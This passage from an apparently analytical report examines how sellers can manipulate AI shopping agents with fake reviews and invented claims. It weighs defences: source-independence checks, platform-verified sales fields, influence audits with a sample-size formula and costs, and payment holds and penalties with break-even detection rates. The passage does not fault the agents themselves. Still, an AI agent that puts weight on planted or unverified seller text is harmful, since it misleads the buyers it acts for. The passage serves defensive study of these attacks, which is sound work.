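If one attacker controls all three, the risk goes back up to 10%. Pages that only seem independent can fool an agent too, so besides counting sources, the agent needs to know who owns them and where they got their information. This requirement favours famous brands, because an honest new seller may have no independent coverage.

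Marketplaces can check some claims against their own records, which show how many units a seller has sold there, how many buyers returned them and whether a reviewer placed an order. A marketplace could put this information in a field that sellers can't edit and have agents rely on that field instead of the listing's own best-seller claim. Sellers would then gain much less from inventing 100,000 customers.

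Checking sellers' claims against a platform's sales records wouldn't help with a claim that a pump lasts ten years, since those records can't confirm it. An honest seller with 100,000 customers on other sites would look like a beginner. The agent also has to trust the platform, which may earn more when people buy expensive products or the platform's own products.

Checking claims and comparing sources make invented evidence less useful, but they don't stop an agent from giving too much weight to a true claim.

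### Audits and penalties

An audit can measure influence even when the text contains no command, provided the operator has saved the pages and can rerun the request with and without the suspect text. If the selection rate is *s*₁ without the text and *s*₂ with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

*n* = 7.84 × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)²

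runs of each kind. For a rise from 10% to 20%, *n* is about 200. For a rise from 10% to 12%, it is about 3,800. If a run costs 10 cents, the two audits cost about $40 and $770. Operators can therefore afford to look for large effects routinely, but would need a reason to look for small ones.

An honest description can also raise sales, so a positive result doesn't prove wrongdoing. If an operator tested 100,000 harmless listings this way, about 2,500 would appear to benefit from their text by chance. Testing those again would leave about 60, and someone would still have to find out whether the claims were false or who wrote the reviews. The operator would also have to store records of what people shopped for, which would reduce their privacy. An operator that favours a sponsor has little reason to report itself, so regulators or consumer groups would need to run their own tests.

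Audits raise *p*, but delisting and fines do little to deter throwaway shops. Delaying payments gives these shops something to lose. In the earlier example, the attacker sells 2,000 products at $50 over the year. If the platform keeps its 15% commission and holds the rest for 60 days, it has about $14,000 of the seller's money at any time. The attack gains $9,800, so if the platform can keep the held money when it catches the seller, the attack becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds 70%.

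Honest new sellers would also wait two months for their money while paying for stock. Wrongly delisting one, perhaps because a rival framed it, could put it out of business. A platform should therefore allow an appeal before it keeps any money, even though this gives dishonest sellers more time.

Penalties deter more when other measures have already reduced the attacker's gain. With the $50,000 penalty used earlier, the original attack stops paying at a 19.6% chance of being caught. If platforms and operators halve the number of sessions, the margin and the attack's effect on the agent, the gain after costs falls to $1,050 and the attack stops paying at a 2.1% chance of being caught.
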